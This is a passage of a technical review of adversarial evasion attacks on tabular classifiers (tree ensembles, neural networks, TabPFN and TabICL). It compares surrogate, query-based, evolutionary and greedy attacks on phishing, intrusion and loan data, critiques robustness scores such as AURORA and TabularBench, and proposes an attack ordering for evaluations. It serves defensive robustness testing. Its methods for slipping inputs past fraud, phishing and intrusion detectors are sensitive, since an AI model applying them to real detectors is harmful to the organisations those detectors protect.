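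If the description holds for all 48 features, no valid change exists within the budget. Every row that Square Attack successfully altered would then contain fractional entries, and a greedy search restricted to permitted values would correctly flip no predictions. The paper also mentions URL features with a wide range of values, so some valid changes probably exist. Even so, 0.362 is not a reliable estimate of how easily a real phishing site could evade the detector.

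None of the three attacks is a greedy coordinate search over feature values. ZOO probes one feature at a time but never tests the values it might move that feature to, Square Attack changes random blocks of features, and HopSkipJump changes the whole row at once.

### Borrowing gradients from a surrogate

A surrogate gives a gradient-based attack the slopes that a tree lacks. The attacker trains a neural network on similar data or on the target's own outputs, runs the attack on that network, and submits the altered row to the target. The attack succeeds only if the change transfers, so

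success on target = success on surrogate × transfer rate.

In the one-split example, a surrogate would replace the jump at $50,000 with a smooth slope, and its prediction might flip at $48,000. An attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the surrogate's prediction would stop just above $48,000, where the tree still rejects the application. An attack that uses its whole budget is more likely to pass $50,000. An attacker can therefore learn from a surrogate which way to change a feature but still misjudge how far to change it.

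### Label-only attacks and transferred gradients

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) compared two query-based attacks with five transferred gradient attacks on XGBoost, LightGBM, GradientBoost (another boosted ensemble) and a random forest. The query-based attacks were HopSkipJump and the boundary attack, which starts from a random row of the other class and moves back towards the original without estimating a direction. The table gives the range of success rates over the four targets, in per cent.

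| Data | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | Transferred gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Twitter users | 100 | 98 to 100 | 3 to 86 |
| Intensive-care survival | 99 to 100 | 98 to 100 | 8 to 49 |
| Video quality | 66 to 83 | 50 to 68 | 50 to 51 |

These figures do not show that querying is the stronger method, because the comparison did not equalize how much the attacks changed each row or how many queries they made. The boundary attack averaged about 300 queries per row on the Twitter data and almost 60,000 on the video data, and HopSkipJump usually needed more than 100,000, while a transferred attack made only one. On the Twitter data, the query-based attacks changed about 103 features and the transferred attacks changed about 7.

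The near-perfect success rates also result largely from how the attacks start. Both query-based attacks begin with a row that the target already assigns to the other class, so they succeed before they begin to shrink the change. Only immutable features and other validity rules can prevent this initial success. Such restrictions may explain the lower rates on the video data, where the attacker could alter just 9 of 23 features.

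The five transferred attacks differ in how they choose features. All five fooled the surrogate on 98.9 per cent of the Twitter rows. Against GradientBoost, the attack that chose features at random succeeded on 13.7 per cent of all rows, while the one that chose them by their importance in a separately trained random forest succeeded on 85.7 per cent. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the features that the target uses. Greedy search finds them by testing features, but Itzhakev and colleagues did not include a greedy search.

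Transferred attacks are much faster when there are many rows to attack. The reported times per example are 518 seconds for query-based attacks and 244 seconds for transferred ones, but 240 of those 244 seconds go into training models that the attacker can reuse. At these rates, attacking 1,000 examples would take about 144 hours with queries and about an hour with transfer.

### Foundation models under CAPGD and CAA

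TabPFN and TabICL, two tabular foundation models, are transformers pretrained mainly on synthetic tables. They classify a new row by reading labelled rows from the user's table as context, without further training. Because both models are neural networks, gradient-based attacks can run on them directly.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports CAPGD and CAA attacks on both foundation models, under an L2 budget of 0.5 and with feature constraints. It also reports attacks on two tree ensembles. CAPGD can't run on these, so their CAA figures come from MOEVA, CAA's evolutionary stage. The table shows robust accuracy on the critical class, in per cent.

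| Data | Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| Loans | TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| Loans | Random forest | 64.6 | – | 27.5 |
| Loans | XGBoost | 67.9 | – | 10.3 |
| Phishing | TabPFNv2 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| Phishing | TabICL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 95.9 | – | 48.3 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 97.4 | – | 16.3 |
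| Intensive care | TabPFNv2 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| Intensive care | TabICL | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |
| Intensive care | Random forest | 49.3 | – | 11.0 |
| Intensive care | XGBoost | 80.4 | – | 35.7 |

Adding MOEVA to CAPGD lowered robust accuracy by a further 22 percentage points on average on the foundation models, compared with about 5 on the five conventional networks in the same study. TabICL on the phishing data accounts for much of the difference, but the foundation-model average is still 14 points excluding that case. Access to gradients is evidently not enough to make a gradient-based attack reliable on these models. The paper mentions that TabPFNv2 is sometimes numerically unstable, which might contribute, but it doesn't test this.

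Raising MOEVA's generations from 50 to 200 more than halved robust accuracy on the phishing data for both models and lowered it on the intensive-care data, but made no meaningful difference on the loan data. Raising CAPGD's iterations from 5 to 20 had little effect, but this test ran inside CAA, where MOEVA can break the rows that CAPGD misses. CAPGD alone might have gained more from the extra iterations.

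Doubling the L2 budget from 0.5 to 1.0 barely changed the phishing results, but running more generations did change them, so the measured accuracy there seems to depend more on search effort than on the allowed distance. More search takes a lot of compute on these models. A complete CAA run took about one GPU hour on average, and MOEVA accounted for over 90 per cent of that time. A greedy search that makes thousands of queries per row would also need a lot of compute.

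Testing a defence only with gradient-based attacks can overstate its robustness. One defence replaced rows in TabPFNv2's context with adversarial examples from CAPGD and left the model's weights unchanged. On the phishing data, this raised robust accuracy from 47.6 to 94.7 per cent under CAPGD, but only from 25.2 to 25.9 per cent under CAA.

### Transferred examples against direct search on trees

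The same study tested each model's adversarial examples on all the others. For the two tree ensembles, the results compare direct evolutionary search with examples transferred from neural networks. Nearly all of the transferred examples come from gradient attacks, since CAPGD alone accounts for roughly 95 per cent or more of the successes on the source networks shown here. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with the best of the five conventional networks as the source.

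| Data | Target | Direct MOEVA | Best transfer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Random forest | 27.5 | 6.5 | VIME |
| Loans | XGBoost | 10.3 | 10.2 | VIME |
| Phishing | Random forest | 48.3 | 76.3 | RLN |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 16.3 | 46.6 | TabTransformer |
| Intensive care | Random forest | 11.0 | 11.9 | TabNet |
| Intensive care | XGBoost | 35.7 | 60.8 | TabTransformer |

Direct search was clearly stronger in three cases, transfer was clearly stronger in one, and the other two were nearly equal. On the loan forest, MOEVA's direct search makes about 10,000 queries per row with its default settings, but robust accuracy was still 21 points higher against it than against transferred examples, which were built without querying the forest. The direct search had therefore missed many valid adversarial examples within its budget.

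Choosing the best source network after seeing the results overstates how well transfer attacks work, because an attacker without access to the target could not know in advance which network to use. On the forest trained on the loan data, examples from STG left robust accuracy at 55.4 per cent. An evaluator with access to the target, however, can replay examples from every source.

Transfer attacks also worked against the foundation models. On the loan data, examples from VIME lowered the accuracy of TabPFNv2 to 9.9 per cent and TabICL to 8.8, about as far as direct attacks with CAA did. A copy of the target model can be a worse surrogate if its context differs. Examples from a TabPFNv2 with a different 10,000 loans as context left the target's accuracy at 32.6 per cent, compared with 9.2 when the contexts were identical.

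### Surrogate PGD against random noise

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* examines how much of an attack's success comes from its direction and how much from changing the row at all. The researchers attacked TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network traffic datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. For each target, they trained a small neural network to reproduce its probabilities, ran 50 steps of PGD with momentum on that network, and tested the resulting rows on the target. As a control, they shifted every feature by a random amount between −ε and ε.

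Against XGBoost on N-BaIoT, with ε at 0.50 standard deviations, the attack changed 64.7 per cent of correct predictions, compared with 26.1 per cent for noise. The surrogate therefore provided a useful direction for attacking XGBoost, whose own gradient is zero almost everywhere. The gap widened to 52 percentage points at a smaller budget of ε = 0.10.

For TabICL on CIC-IDS2017, the attack's lead over noise was 35.1 points at ε = 0.05 but only 0.6 at ε = 0.50. Its success rate is high at the larger budget mostly because almost any disturbance of that size can fool the model. On N-BaIoT, the lead was instead 0.1 points at the smallest budget and 51.4 at the largest.

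The noise has the same limit per feature as the attack but is usually smaller. A uniform draw between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square size of 0.58ε, while PGD can move every feature by the full ε, so its change can be up to 1.7 times as large in L2. Part of the gap may come from this difference in size. A control that moved each feature by exactly ε, up or down at random, would separate the effect of size from the effect of optimisation.

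The surrogates agreed with their targets on about 98 to 99 per cent of unaltered rows. This is weaker evidence of a good imitation than it seems, because any two classifiers that are right almost every time will agree almost every time, even if their boundaries differ. The attack could also change any feature and enforced no relations between features, so its successes may include traffic that no device could send.

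### Greedy search and attacks built for trees

The studies in this section leave the contest between greedy search and gradients on trees and foundation models largely untested:

| Study | Attacks | Greedy search over feature values? |
|---|---|---|
| Rajhans and Khawarey | ZOO, Square Attack, HopSkipJump | No |
| Itzhakev and colleagues | Boundary attack, HopSkipJump, transferred gradients | No |
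| *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* | CAPGD, CAA, transfer | No |
| *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* | Surrogate PGD, random noise | No |

Kireev et al. and Melo et al. successfully attacked boosted trees with greedy search, but neither study used a surrogate model to run a gradient-based attack on those trees.

The label-only attack in *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) uses greedy search only to shrink a change that already causes a misclassification. Its targets include random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost and TabPFN. The attack first changes the row at random until it crosses the decision boundary. It then picks the feature with the largest change, weighted by the feature's estimated influence on the prediction, and moves it slightly back towards its original value. It keeps the move if the model is still wrong.

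Kazoom and colleagues report targeted success rates above 95 per cent in 3 to 8 iterations. The attack can need more queries than iterations, because estimating each feature's influence also requires model evaluations. In two of the five datasets, on tic-tac-toe boards and a balance scale, a fixed rule determines the class from the features. Changing a square on the board can change who has won, so some of the flipped predictions may be correct.

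Attacks designed for tree ensembles date back at least to 2016 work by Kantchelian and colleagues, which Kazoom and colleagues cite along with a 2024 method that speeds up repeated attacks. Such attacks can exploit the trees' structure directly. Every row ends in one leaf of each tree, and each leaf corresponds to a range of values for the features tested on the way to it, so the attacker can look for a set of leaves, one per tree, whose combined score flips the prediction and whose ranges are compatible. If one leaf requires an income above $50,000 and another an income below $48,000, no row can reach both. Choosing leaves for all the trees together can find changes that work only in combination.

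## Choosing attacks for a robustness evaluation

A robustness evaluation needs several attacks, a way to combine their results and a plan for dividing the computation among them. Existing comparisons don't justify relying on a single attack. CAPGD beat BF* on most of the neural networks, but an adapted PGD lost to Universal Greedy on card payment data, and nobody has compared greedy search with transferred gradients on tree ensembles. Carlini and colleagues also warn that no attack is strongest everywhere, because each one makes assumptions about the model.

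### Counting a row as broken if any attack breaks it

A row is not robust if a permitted change flips its prediction, and it doesn't matter which attack finds that change. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the model still classifies row x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The combined result is then

robust accuracy = mean over rows x of [minimum over attacks a of f(a(x))].

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this attack bundling and contrasts it with reporting only the strongest single attack. If 100 attacks each break a different one of 100 rows, each attack alone leaves robust accuracy at 99 per cent, but together they break every row.

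Averaging over attacks hides even more. In the earlier example of 100 loan applications, the gradient-based attack broke 30 rows, greedy search broke 45, and 20 rows fell to both:

| Method | Robust accuracy | After adding an attack that breaks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average over attacks | 62.5% | 75% |
| Strongest single attack | 55% | 55% |
| Row by row | 45% | 45% |

With an average, a useless attack makes the model look more robust.

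If an evaluation combines several attacks and its validity check lets some impossible rows through, each extra attack adds more false successes. Models with random outputs can also make attacks look more successful than they are, because an attacker who tries often enough will eventually get a wrong answer by chance. For these models, Goodfellow suggests choosing the altered row that does best on average over repeated calls to the model.

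The row-by-row figure assumes that the attacker can try many attacks and keep the best result. A fraudster who has no copy of the model and can submit only one application is a weaker attacker.

### A score of 65 or 13 for the same model

Silva and colleagues built AURORA, an open-source tool that runs several attacks on a tabular model and summarises the results in one score. They tested it on CatBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model, trained to detect network intrusions from two numeric and two categorical features. Before any attack, the model was 99.3 per cent accurate on 1,000 test rows. The table shows the attacks that aimed at any wrong class, with outputs adjusted to respect feature types.

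| Attack | Predictions changed | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 89.2% | 0.17 s |
| HopSkipJump | 42.9% | 196 s |
| Boundary attack | 9.4% | 422 s |
| ZOO | 0% | 2.2 s |

ZOO's failure is unsurprising given its results on XGBoost. A2PM uses information about the data's distribution, and the researchers configured it by hand for these four features. They ran the other attacks mostly on default settings, so the results in the table partly reflect how carefully they configured each attack.

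AURORA's robustness score is

100 − (T + M + D) / 3,

where T is the success rate of attacks aimed at a chosen class, M is the share of predictions that changed, and D is the relative loss of accuracy, all in per cent. Averaged over the attacks, the score was 65, which AURORA labels "robust". With the strongest attack for each of the three parts, it was 13, or "not robust".

The plain average of the published rates is about 66, close to the reported 65. Including ZOO, an attack that changed nothing, raises the model's score by about 12 points. Without it, the average would be about 54, and the label would drop to "moderately robust".

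All three parts of the score of 13 come from A2PM, so it is not a row-by-row worst case either. A2PM left 113 of the 1,000 rows correctly classified, and if another attack caused some of those to be misclassified, the score doesn't reflect it. The researchers published the altered rows, so anyone can check the overlap between attacks.

The equal weights are also hard to justify. For a model that is almost always right before the attack, M and D measure nearly the same thing (89.2 and 88.6 for A2PM). Changed predictions therefore make up about two thirds of the score, and success against a chosen class makes up one third. A fraud team that cares only about fraud passing as legitimate would want different weights.

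### How AURORA discounts distant rows

AURORA reduces T and M if the altered rows are too far from the originals. Its distance combines the scaled changes to numeric features with the number of one-hot columns that changed. The discount starts at the threshold

H = 2C + Σ |median of numeric feature j|,

where C is the number of categorical features. If the distance exceeds H by an amount x, AURORA multiplies the rate by

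- 1 − 0.9x/H, if x is at most H,
- H / (20(x − H/2)), if x is larger.

On the intrusion data, H is about 4.03. A distance of 6.05 gives a weight of 0.55, and twice the threshold gives 0.10. HopSkipJump without adjustment for feature types changed 81.8 per cent of predictions at a distance of 147. The formula reduces that rate to 0.12 per cent.

The threshold is a poor test of plausibility. Its 2C term lets an attack switch every category, even if the resulting combination never occurs. It also depends on each feature's median, which doesn't measure how far the feature can reasonably move. Suppose a bank records the share of credit used, scaled from 0 to 1, with a median of 0.1. If it recorded the unused share instead, the median would be 0.9 and the threshold would rise by 0.8, although the data would contain the same information.

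The discount is also the same for good and bad rows. The published figures match a single weight for each attack, calculated from its median distance. If 60 per cent of an attack's rows are close to the originals and 40 per cent are absurd, all of them can receive full weight. As the paper describes it, AURORA also penalises invalid categories, but only once the distance exceeds the threshold.

D is not discounted. With the unadjusted attacks, the worst-case score was 73, and nearly all of the 27 lost points came from D, which still counted the invalid rows. Silva and colleagues warn that this "robust" rating reflects unsuitable attacks. A simpler approach is to reject each invalid row and report the distances of the valid ones separately. AURORA would also need rules that relate features to each other, which Silva and colleagues leave to future work.

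### One standard attack for many models

An evaluator comparing models has a reason to use the same attack on all of them. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy tested more than 200 neural networks with CAA, their own attack, which they considered the strongest available. The benchmark covers the four datasets of the 2024 comparison and a fifth on malware. It uses the same five network designs, trained with and without adversarial examples and synthetic data.

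The scores can be compared directly because the benchmark fixes the data, the constraints, the L2 budget and the attack's settings. On the phishing data, the five undefended networks had accuracies between 92.5 and 94.4 per cent without an attack, but between 8.9 and 58.0 per cent under CAA. The standard attack has to enforce constraints because, among the benchmark's networks without adversarial training, robustness to attacks that ignored the relations between features did not predict robustness to attacks that respected them.

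However, the scores compare resistance to CAA at only one level of effort. The botnet network that collapsed under a longer search would look excellent at the standard settings. The malware results may also overstate robustness. CAA lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points on any undefended network, and the researchers call these models completely robust. But they also call this dataset the hardest to attack, since each constraint involves most of its 24,222 features. Accuracy would also have stayed high if CAA couldn't satisfy the constraints.

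Testing at a single perturbation budget can also hide differences between defences. On the phishing data, the adversarially trained TabNet fell from 91.8 per cent at the standard budget to zero at a budget of 5, while a version that was also trained on synthetic data stayed above 40 per cent.

Developers can also tune their models to a public standard attack. The benchmark's own example code trains a network on CAA examples, and CAA would then score that network. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark lacks adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for a particular defence. The benchmark also covers only two-class problems and no tree ensembles. Adding attacks to CAA is easy, but evaluators would then need to recalculate earlier scores. A reasonable compromise is to report the standard CAA score for comparison, along with a second score that includes every other attack the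 evaluator tried.

### Dividing a query budget among attacks

CAA always runs the same two attacks with the same settings. Scionis and colleagues instead choose how many forward and backward passes each attack gets. They ran a pool of gradient-based attacks on 17 defended image classifiers and recorded how close each came to the pool's best results as its passes increased. Starting from no attacks, their procedure repeatedly makes the purchase with the highest value of

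(index after − index before) / extra passes.

The procedure uses the index described earlier, which reaches 1 if no attack in the pool does better. If 500 extra passes for one attack raise the index by 0.05 and 100 for another raise it by 0.02, the procedure adds the 100 passes first because they give a larger gain per pass. Universal Greedy chooses feature changes in the same way, by progress per dollar.

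The resulting shares were very unequal. With 12,000 passes per image and a limit on the number of changed values (L0), 8,500 went to different runs of one attack and only 300 to another. The researchers then tested the allocations on 13 classifiers that they had not used to choose them:

| Norm | Mean index, 4,000 passes | Mean index, 12,000 passes | At least as good as AutoAttack, 12,000 passes |
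|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.978 | 0.989 | 13 of 13 |
| L2 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 12 of 13 |
| L∞ | 0.993 | 0.996 | 10 of 13 |

Tripling the budget added about one point at most. However, the index measures the distance to the best attack in the pool, not to the true minimum, and the budget excludes the computation needed to run the whole pool on the 17 reference classifiers.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest rejecting a new model early if it already looks weaker after 4,000 passes than an established one does after 12,000, because more passes can only lower the new model's curve. This saves time, but the established model's curve is also an upper bound, so an attack outside the pool could lower it and reverse the ranking.

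These results come from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, without feature constraints or search-based attacks. The principle of spending passes where they break the most new rows should carry over to tables, but the specific allocations should not. The cap of 1,000 passes per attack would allow MOEVA only about ten generations per row, whereas the botnet network's weakness appeared between 100 and 200 generations. If most of the reference models were phishing networks, on which CAPGD does well, the procedure could also give MOEVA too few passes for data like the botnet traffic, where CAPGD broke nothing. A tabular version would need search attacks in the pool, a higher cap and reference models with varied constraints. *TabularBench*'s collection of trained networks would be a good starting point, but it contains no tree models.

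### Testing a defence with its own training attack

Carlini and colleagues advise against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, because the model may have adapted only to that attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues give a clear example from peer-to-peer lending. They trained three kinds of model on loan data, either unaltered or with 20 per cent adversarial examples, and tested each on several attacks. Salt-and-pepper noise was the only attack that used no gradients. It sets some features to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories at random.

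The table shows the transformer's ROC AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random repaid loan above a random defaulted one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training data | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With FGSM examples | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With a mixture of attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

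The FGSM-trained model did better under FGSM than without an attack, which should not happen if the attack works. The researchers explain that FGSM shifts the changeable features by a fixed amount and that the model learned to recognise this shift. The attack also seems to have altered only defaulted loans, since the models identified the same share of repaid loans with and without it. If so, the model could use the shift to identify defaulted loans. PGD adds little as a second test because it leaves almost the same pattern in the data.

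The defended model identified 68.4 per cent of defaulted loans without an attack and 94.4 per cent under FGSM, so an attacker would have done better to leave the applications unchanged. If the evaluator counts the unaltered row as one of the attacker's options, the model identifies at most 68.4 per cent of defaults. The undefended transformer identified 65.6 per cent under FGSM, so the defence's apparent gain falls from 28.8 percentage points to at most 2.8.

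FGSM training didn't help against salt-and-pepper noise, while training on the mixture did. But the mixture included this kind of noise, so that test isn't independent either. The same pattern appeared on loans from a second platform, Prosper. None of the tests used greedy or evolutionary search, so we don't know whether these defences would withstand an attacker who looks for the best change without gradients.

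### A procedure for testing one model

Before running any attack, the evaluator should set the budget, the changeable features and the validity rules. The procedure starts with the rows that the model classifies correctly, and each step runs only on rows that no earlier step has made the model misclassify. The order of the steps is a judgement based on how much computation each one needs and on the comparisons in the earlier sections.

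1. **Use gradients if the model has them.** CAPGD is the best-supported choice for neural networks and tabular foundation models. In the 2024 comparison it was faster than BF* and, in most settings, stronger.

2. **Replay examples from other models if there are no gradients.** For a tree ensemble, the evaluator can attack several neural networks trained on the same data and submit the results to the trees, at one query per altered row. This beat direct evolutionary search on the loan forest but did much worse on the phishing forest, so it can't replace direct search.

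3. **Run greedy search if the attacker can make only a few changes or has to pay for them.** Universal Greedy's results on card payments support this step for categorical features with prices. If a row has only a few thousand valid combinations, the evaluator should test them all instead. If the data has many numeric features and an L2 budget, greedy search can wait until last, because BF* added almost nothing to CAPGD and MOEVA. Using greedy search early on tree ensembles is a judgement based on how trees work.

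4. **Run a broader search on the surviving rows.** MOEVA is the natural choice if the model returns scores, since it broke many rows that CAPGD and BF* missed. If the model returns only labels, HopSkipJump is an option. The evidence for it is thin, but in AURORA's test it changed over four times as many predictions as the boundary attack in less than half the time. For a small set of priced changes, uniform-cost search also works with labels alone.

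5. **Increase the effort until success levels off.** Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that twice as many iterations do not break more rows.

On tabular data, this last check can pass too early. The RLN network's robustness on the botnet data barely fell when MOEVA's generations doubled from 50 to 100, but collapsed when they doubled again to 200. A safer rule, though again a judgement, is to follow the doubling test with a run ten times as long on a random sample of the rows that the attack failed to break. If the longer run breaks none of 100 sampled rows, it would probably break no more than about 3 per cent of the remaining unbroken rows.

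Carlini and colleagues expect gradient-based attacks to do better than gradient-free ones, and treat the reverse as a sign of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist. On tabular data, the constraints can also make gradient-based attacks do worse. To find out which is the cause, the evaluator can rerun the gradient-based attack without constraints. If it then succeeds, as plain PGD did on every botnet row in 2021, the gradients are usable and the difficulty lies in producing valid rows.

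Running the steps in this order saves a lot of computation. Suppose a neural network classifies 1,000 rows correctly and each row has 40 changeable features. The success counts in this table are invented, and the amounts of computation per row come from the earlier examples.

| Step | Rows attacked | Queries or passes per row | Total | Rows broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPGD | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 600 |
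| Greedy search | 400 | 1,900 | 760,000 | 100 |
| MOEVA | 300 | 10,000 | 3,000,000 | 120 |

Robust accuracy on these rows is at most 18 per cent. Finding this bound takes about 3.8 million queries and passes, compared with about 11.9 million if all three attacks were run on every row. An evaluator who can run only 20 passes per row has to stop after CAPGD and report an upper bound of 40 per cent. The long run on 100 survivors would add 10 million queries, so the sample may have to be smaller if the model is slow.

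These counts can't rank the attacks, because MOEVA saw only rows that the other two had failed to break.
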